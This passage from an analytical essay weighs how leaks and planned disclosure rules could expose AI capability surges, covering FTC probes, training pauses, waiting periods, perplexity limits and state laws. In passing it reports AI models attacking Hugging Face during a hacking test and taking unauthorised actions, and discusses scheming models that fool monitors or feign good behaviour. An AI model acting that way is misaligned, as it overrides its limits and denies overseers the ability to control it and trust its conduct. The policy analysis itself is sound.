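Mills (2026) reports in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* that top Democrats demanded new restrictions the next day. But a warning that models are too dangerous to release can also be used to argue for more secrecy. According to Mills, some people want the strongest models to stay inside the companies, which would sell access to selected products built on them. This would reduce misuse by customers, but it would also widen the internal-external gap and leave a few people in sole control of the best systems, which is much of what Kokotajlo fears. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

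### Would the scrutiny have come anyway?

On 30 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. This was the largest federal inquiry of the autumn, and it did not begin with any of these leaks. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that the inquiry was under way before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

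The later exposures may have made the inquiry broader or more urgent. On 14 October the FTC sent both companies demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, an FTC spokesperson told Curi (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors that day, and said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

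The FTC's powers are poorly suited to a capability surge. It can investigate unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, but a model that only its developer uses has no consumers. The agency could still investigate whether a company misled the public about its safety practices. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, suspects that AI firms are frightening Americans to get lawmakers to pass rules that keep out smaller competitors. Someone who hopes a leak will bring in outside experts to look for misaligned models may instead get an investigation into something else.

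Governments also had reasons to act besides the leaks. In June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit its next release, and Anthropic had already withdrawn access to two of its models because of a Commerce Department directive, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). In September an Anthropic researcher's resignation drew public attention to AI risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. Because these events happened within a few months, it isn't possible to say how much scrutiny any one leak produced.

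A proper test would compare these months with similar months in which nothing leaked, but no such comparison exists. A rough substitute is to look at what outsiders learned without a leak, through deliberate disclosures by the companies and outside testers. In August Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff were using heavily, and said it had no plans to release the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, documented 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

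Deliberate disclosure can also lead to stronger action than a leak. In October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on government websites. A new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, responded by announcing that all AI companies must report incidents immediately. None of the six leaks and exposures produced a federal rule that quickly. However, the response might have had more to do with the government being a victim than with how the news came out. Companies may also disclose more because they expect reporters to find out.

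### Did rivals speed up?

None of the reporting on these cases describes a rival that sped up in response. The closest case is a model similar to Mythos that OpenAI was finishing in April and also planned to limit to a small group of companies. OpenAI must have started work on it before the Mythos leak, because Axios reported on it only twelve days after the leak, far too little time to develop such a model from scratch.

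The labs' leaders reacted to the July attack, at least in public, by calling for slower development. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that a source told Axios the attack had started a wider change in how the labs thought about building larger models safely. This reaction doesn't fit the prediction that news about a leading lab will set off a race, but it might be expected if the news was mainly about a dangerous failure, since a rival has more reason to copy a success.

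But the lack of visible racing is weak evidence that none occurred. A company could move researchers to a new project or give it more chips without telling anyone, and the results might take many months to appear. Foreign governments would be even less likely than companies to announce a change of plan. If Kokotajlo is right that the labs are already racing about as hard as they can, even a leak that frightened them would change little.

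The year's leaks are even less informative about theft. Apart from Claude Code, they gave outsiders nothing to run or rebuild, so a rival had to catch up through its own research. They therefore provide no evidence on Levin's concern that a stolen model would use up the time a careful leader needs. They also did not reveal a lab so far ahead that its competitors might panic. In November the sources described much stronger unreleased models at both Anthropic and OpenAI, which would give each company some reason to think the other was close.

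### Pausing while competitors carry on

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and it said the extra safety work had significantly set back its research. It now requires software to monitor the reasoning of powerful models during many kinds of training and testing. After a severe alert, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

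These changes came after the attack, but its exposure may not have caused them. OpenAI might have made most of them even if it had discovered the attack privately. It had a separate reason to delay its Astra model, because it could not rule out that Astra's hacking ability had reached the level it calls "critical".

Anthropic did not join the pause. It said in August that its most capable models would not need one if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Later in the year, it told Mills that it had delayed the main training of a recent model to allow for more security. This is evidence that a leading lab will sometimes slow down to improve security, although Anthropic did not attribute the delay to a leak.

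OpenAI's pause was also short in some respects. It released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after news of the delay, and its president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Within a week, OpenAI revealed that it had an even more powerful model. On 26 September it announced another pause in training its most capable models, and two days later confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

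US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "we can't pause", because China would not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). By then, leaks had revealed a good deal about the faults in American models, but they had given Bessent no reason to believe that a Chinese lab would stop if an American one did. Fudenberg and Koh's models suggest that a firm may wait for proof that its rival has stopped before it stops too. The employees who signed the July letter wanted governments to develop ways to provide that proof.

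## Rules that would replace leaks with planned disclosure

Most of what people hope to gain from a leak is information, which a company can instead disclose on a schedule. It could tell regulators and the public about a capability surge without giving anyone the weights or the methods behind it. Proposals differ on whether to inform everyone or only a few inspectors, and on whether to do so before or after a new model starts helping to build the next one.

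### Publishing scores and safety cases

Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball disagree about how far governments should regulate AI, but in 2024 they proposed four measures in Time's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*. A company would tell the public when it first saw a major new capability in one of its models, even if the model was still in development. It would publish the goals and rules it was training its models to follow, and a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that its models are safe enough. The law would protect employees who reported misconduct. None of these measures would require a company to reveal how it trains its models.

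Kokotajlo's later essay for the AI Futures Project proposes more specific rules. Once a company's models reached an agreed score on certain benchmarks, the company would keep a public table of the best results by any of its models, released or not. At least ten thousand outside researchers would be able to query every model the company was still using internally, to look for faults and work on alignment. Their queries would be heavily monitored, and they would never have access to the weights. The company would keep its safety case up to date and take public comments on it, and employees could criticise it online without getting their posts approved first.

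The table of scores reveals the least. It would disclose that a surge had happened, and people would believe it more readily than an anonymous tip because the company would be vouching for it. Giving researchers access reveals evidence of how the models behave and some of their outputs, so it carries some risk of distillation. If one in a hundred of Kokotajlo's researchers secretly worked for a rival, each would need to collect 160,000 exchanges to match the 16 million that Anthropic says three Chinese labs took from Claude, and monitors should notice. But alignment researchers would particularly want to read a model's hidden reasoning, which is also what copiers most want, so fewer exchanges might be more useful to a rival.

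Kokotajlo admits that bad actors would learn some things sooner and that the same small group would still make the important decisions, though many more people would join the argument. His list would therefore do more to expose a misaligned model than to restrain executives who already knew about the danger and carried on.

### Evaluators inside the company

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, outlines a federal law that would rely more on selected inspectors than on the public. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the details. A company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and it would have to disclose serious incidents publicly. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and evaluators embedded in the company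 would have roughly an employee's access. The government could stop a company from training a model, using it internally or releasing it.

Lifland supports these rules, though he expects disputes over what to block because nobody can yet measure the risks well. The public would learn about serious incidents directly but depend on the evaluators for much of the rest.

A recent example suggests that evaluators can improve on what a company publishes. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read the private version and calculated from one of its indicators that the speed-up was 1.97. The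 public statement wasn't false, but readers could easily have taken it to mean that the company was well short of doubling its pace.

Amodei had acknowledged this problem in September. Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but he wrote that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026).

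Evaluators also face limits on what they can publish. When METR assessed Anthropic's acceleration, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR kept the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, but they still have to trust METR's conclusion.

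Ajeya Cotra, the METR evaluator who wrote about total research transparency, thinks this asks too much of anyone's judgement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that "verifying" a company's safety claims is premature because there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on alignment tests simply because its developer trained it to. Cotra wants the evidence itself to be open so that scientists can debate it. In the earlier Planned Obsolescence post, she says that researchers at competing companies have perhaps the most relevant expertise for spotting bad practice. Those researchers are also best able to use the evidence to catch up.

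### A wait before a model helps to build the next one

Amodei also proposes a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic has begun with a shorter wait. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on making future models more capable.

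Each new frontier model would have its own wait, so the delays would add up, but the company would continue its research in the meantime with the best model already in use. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Lifland expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. His estimates come from the same group's modelling, so they aren't independent of Gould and Bostock's.

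In an earlier essay, Amodei hoped that pacing might gain "even an extra year or two". A 60-day wait is much shorter. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the 14-day version. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate today's models from a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would then delay that level by only 84 days, even if the company did no useful research during them.

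The four-month wait could still use up much of an American leader's lead if Chinese developers carried on. The best open-weight models trail the best public ones by about four months on Epoch AI's general index, although the leaders' unreleased models add to that lead. Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and he wants tighter controls on chips to slow China down. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, more than any American lead would allow without an agreement with China.

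The waiting period discloses nothing by itself, because a company could keep a model secret for 90 days and then start using it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests a version that would at least create a record. The company would send an auditor a *hash* of the model, a short fingerprint calculated from its exact weights. It could then use that version of the model only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The wait would start at 10 days and perhaps rise to 90. The auditor would learn that the model existed and when the waiting period began. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from a hash, so a thief who stole the auditor's files would gain very little.

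### Should the public have the model during the wait?

Brinton would let labs do their internal AI research only with models they had already released to the public. That would close the gap between internal and public models for the models that matter most in a surge. The rule has no waiting period, so a company could release a model and use it for research the same day. Brinton concedes that the rule would not slow development enough on its own, but expects it to largely preserve the companies' revenue and the American lead over China.

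In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, an essay of 2 December, Patel (2026) accepts Amodei's waiting period but adds that the public must be able to use the model for at least 90 days before it helps to build its successor. Without this rule, Patel expects companies to stop releasing anything close to their best models. Releasing a model takes filters, legal work and extra training for tasks such as designing slides, none of which helps with AI research. A release that threatens more jobs may also provoke a political reaction, while research done in private attracts less attention.

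Some of Patel's evidence for this comes from a leak. In a letter, the investment fund Situational Awareness estimated that Anthropic's own staff and systems now account for about a third of all use of Claude, up from under a tenth in the first half of the year. It also estimated that more than 70% of the company's computing power goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude. If these figures are right, customers already use less than half of Anthropic's computing power.

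One objection is that a public model gives rivals something to copy. A Chinese lab that ignored the rule could even use an American model for AI research while its American developer was still waiting. Patel replies that the public version could refuse to do advanced AI research. This would help, but ordinary programming looks much like AI research, and a rival could still train its own model on answers to other kinds of question. Refusals would also mean that 90 days of public use showed outsiders very little about how the model acts when building another model, which is the behaviour they most need to see.

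Others object that some models are too dangerous to release, as did many of the insiders who spoke to Axios in November. Patel replies that such a model is even more dangerous when used as an AI researcher, and compares keeping it in-house to leaving a pit bull at home with a baby because it is too dangerous for the park. If a company's monitors cannot catch a user getting help with a bioweapon, Patel sees no reason to trust them to catch a group of AI agents sabotaging the next model. Patel would let companies take as long as they needed to build safeguards before a release, provided they did not use the model for research in the meantime.

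This argument is strongest for misalignment, since a model that deceives its monitors is a problem wherever it runs, but it is weaker for misuse. A company might have a model that follows instructions but gives dangerous help to anyone who finds the right wording. If it were released, thousands of strangers would look for that wording, while most of the company's researchers would have no reason to. So the model could be unfit for release but fairly safe to use for research, at least if the company controlled access to it.

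AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, says the essay made releasing very powerful models seem like a better idea, mainly because a company should take the smaller risk before the larger one. But AdamYedidia doubts that a trouble-free release would be good evidence that a model was safe for AI research, because a scheming model could behave well for 90 days if it expected more freedom afterwards.

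Patel's rule also gives companies less reason to be cautious before a release. Amodei's waiting period starts when training ends, so a company can use it to test the model without losing more research time. Patel's starts at release, so every extra week of testing delays the successor by a week, and a company in a close race might rush its safeguards. Mandatory outside testing, which Amodei proposes, would reduce that danger, but someone would have to decide when the safeguards were good enough.

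A compromise would be to give Kokotajlo's ten thousand researchers access during the wait before general release. They could study the model doing AI research under supervision, a task Patel's public version might refuse. Fewer people could copy or misuse the model. But most voters and legislators would not have used it themselves, and competitors could not use it to keep up with a leader that was gaining too much power.

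### A common limit on training

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants the whole industry to agree on when to stop. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki wrote in September that OpenAI would hold back further scaling as needed but could not solve the problem alone. Enforcing formal safety standards would take wider intervention, including cooperation between countries.

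In late November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggested a measure on which to base such standards. During *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word or fragment of a word in a huge collection of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about text it has not seen. If a model gives the correct next word a probability *p*, its loss on that word is −ln(*p*), and perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity is better, and steady falls in it have accompanied gains in reasoning, mathematics and hacking.

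Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would be good but that other forms of pacing would be better. Pachocki had already listed four difficulties, including that the measure is hard to compare between companies and does not count progress made after pretraining. Larsen and colleagues add that companies could stay within a limit by gaming the measure. For example, a model that never used the letter "Z" could be extremely capable but score badly on ordinary text, because it would fail on every word containing that letter.

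Progress after pretraining may be the larger loophole. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. In a follow-up to Pachocki's post, Anthropic warned that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and to spend the time finding better training methods.

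Whatever happens to the limit, Pachocki has already made a planned disclosure. The post included OpenAI's internal perplexity measurements, which Larsen and colleagues say show a remarkable acceleration over the past year or so. Pachocki admitted that the measurements give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but judged shared safety measures more urgent. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Kokotajlo's response, "More than Anthropic did!" Within two weeks Anthropic had published measurements of its own. One exchange doesn't establish a pattern, but in this case OpenAI revealed that it was speeding up and its closest rival responded, at least in public, by disclosing more.

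Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead have each company log all the work its chips do and publish the share that went to making models more capable. In their example, that share is 66% without pacing and 20% with it. A surge would probably show up in these figures as a growing share for internal research, so the public would not need a leaked investor letter to see it. Dean and Larsen accept that companies could cheat on simple logs, but think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

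### What the law requires in December 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on companies that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use, and a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. The important duty for unreleased models is to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets.

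That office might therefore learn of a surge before the public did, if the company's assessment mentioned it. But a surge could greatly increase capabilities in three months. State law also exempts these summaries from public records requests.

SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so a foreign government could copy a model without triggering a report. Deception by a model counts if the model uses it to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, but not if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. The models that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test and injured nobody, so it is debatable whether OpenAI would have had to report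 the attack.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to companies above the same revenue threshold. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), they will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An annual audit could catch a company that routinely ignored its own framework, but a surge might begin and end between audits.

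Congress has passed nothing comparable. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, but not for a model the company kept to itself. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to Amodei's proposal. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when a new Congress takes over in January 2027.

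None of the three would override stronger state laws. Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they follow the rules. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

The table compares the rules by the five things that can leak from a lab: the fact of a surge, evidence of behaviour, algorithmic secrets, weights and outputs.

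| Rule | What the public would learn | What selected outsiders would learn | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Dean Ball's four measures | The fact of a surge, and the company's safety case | Misconduct that employees report | Secrets, weights, outputs |
| Kokotajlo's list for the AI Futures Project | The fact of a surge, and the company's safety case | Behaviour and outputs, for ten thousand researchers | Secrets, weights |
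| Amodei's principles | Serious incidents | The fact of a surge, behaviour and probably some secrets, for evaluators | Weights, and outputs until release |
| Brinton's rule | The fact of a surge, behaviour and outputs, before research use | Nothing extra | Secrets, weights |
| Patel's amendment | The same, at least 90 days before research use | Nothing extra | Secrets, weights, and perhaps how the model does AI research |
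| Pachocki's limits | The fact of a surge, if pretraining drives it | Nothing extra | Behaviour, secrets, weights, outputs |
| California's SB 53 | Frameworks, and reports on released models | Summaries of internal risk and some incidents, for state officials | Secrets, weights, and outputs until release |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frameworks | Critical incidents within 72 hours, for state officials | Secrets, weights, and outputs until release |
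| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same as in the other two states | Whatever the annual audits find, from 2028 | Secrets, weights, and outputs until release |
| The SAFE AI Act (draft) | Little directly | The fact of a surge and behaviour, for government evaluators | Weights, and outputs until release |

No rule in the table would make weights or methods public. The risk of helping rivals comes mainly from the outputs, which only Brinton and Patel would make available to everyone. However, evaluators who see a company's methods could become targets for spies.

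### Employees who speak up

A company that wants to hide a surge could ignore any of these rules until somebody noticed, and an employee would probably notice first. In January 2025, METR called for much stronger whistleblower protection to assure the public that companies were following their own policies.

California's SB 53 now protects some employees who report dangers through official channels. A company may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also offer an anonymous way to report such concerns internally and keep the employee informed about the response. But these rules cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed something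 alarming would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking, and building a dangerous model in secret may not break any law.

SB 53 does not protect disclosures to the press, so it would not protect the whistleblower in *AI 2027* who gives a memo to the *New York Times*, or most of the people who spoke to Axios in November. The restriction makes sense because an official can read a memo about a misaligned model without showing rivals the methods it describes. The restriction works less well if the officials are already partners in the project, as Kokotajlo expects the White House to be. A state attorney general is at least independent of the White House, but might have nobody on staff who could tell whether the memo was right.
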